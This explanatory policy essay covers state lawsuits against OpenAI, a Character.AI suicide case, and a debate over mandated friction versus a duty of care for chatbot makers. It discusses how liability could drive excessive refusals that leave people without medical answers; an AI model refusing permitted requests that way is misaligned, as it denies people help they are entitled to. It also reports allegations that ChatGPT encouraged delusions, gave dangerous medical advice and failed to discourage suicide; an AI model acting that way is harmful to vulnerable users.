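Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

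OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

The states still have to prove these accusations. They would need evidence of what responses ChatGPT gave people, what OpenAI knew, and whether the product's presentation misled the public. A decision to let the suits proceed would not establish any of this, because at that stage a judge generally assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true.

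An earlier case against another company, Character.AI, illustrates the difference. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had used its companion chatbot heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to continue. The judge accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling helped later plaintiffs, but the judge did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

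American and European courts face a similar question about how to separate software from the information it provides. Claims about missing friction may have an advantage because the lack of an age check or crisis alert is part of the design, regardless of what ideas the chatbot expresses.

### Mandated friction or a duty of care

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argued against mandated friction in August 2026. In November, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued for a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A duty of care generally lets the company choose which steps to take.

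The evidence on friction supports good arguments against mandates. A legislature has to make one rule for many products and millions of people. The simplest rule to write and enforce is a fixed message at a fixed interval, but people learn to ignore such messages. A rule aimed at the riskiest requests would work better, but those requests change with each new model, and legislatures can't amend a statute every few months. A company that has shown the required message may also believe it has done enough.

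However, these arguments apply mainly to rules that require warnings. They are much weaker against a rule that limits what an agent can do, such as a weekly cap on tablet orders, because a cap works even if users ignore it.

A duty of care would let an assistant's maker choose a warning, a scoped mode or a referral, but the maker would have to justify the choice with evidence. If a patient bled after taking aspirin on an assistant's advice, a court could ask whether the maker had tested the assistant on drug interactions, what the tests had found, and whether asking the patient about other medicines would have prevented the harm with little inconvenience to users. The duty would also give product teams a reason to measure harm as well as return visits.

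Under a duty of reasonable care, companies may learn what counts as reasonable only after someone has been hurt and a court has ruled, which can take years. By then, the model will no longer be in use. A small developer may also find it harder than OpenAI to pay for the testing and legal advice needed to show it was careful.

A duty of care could also encourage too many refusals. Someone who is injured by following bad medical advice can sue, but someone who gets no answer and can't reach a doctor will rarely have a case. A company that wants only to reduce its liability would refuse to answer either person. Courts or regulators could counter this by considering the harm from withheld answers when they judge whether a safeguard was reasonable, and by asking the company what happened to the people it turned away.

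If the duty to warn covered only the dangers a company knew about, the safest legal strategy would be to test as little as possible. The duty would also have to cover dangers that reasonable testing would have revealed, and someone would have to decide how much testing is reasonable for a product that people can use for almost anything.
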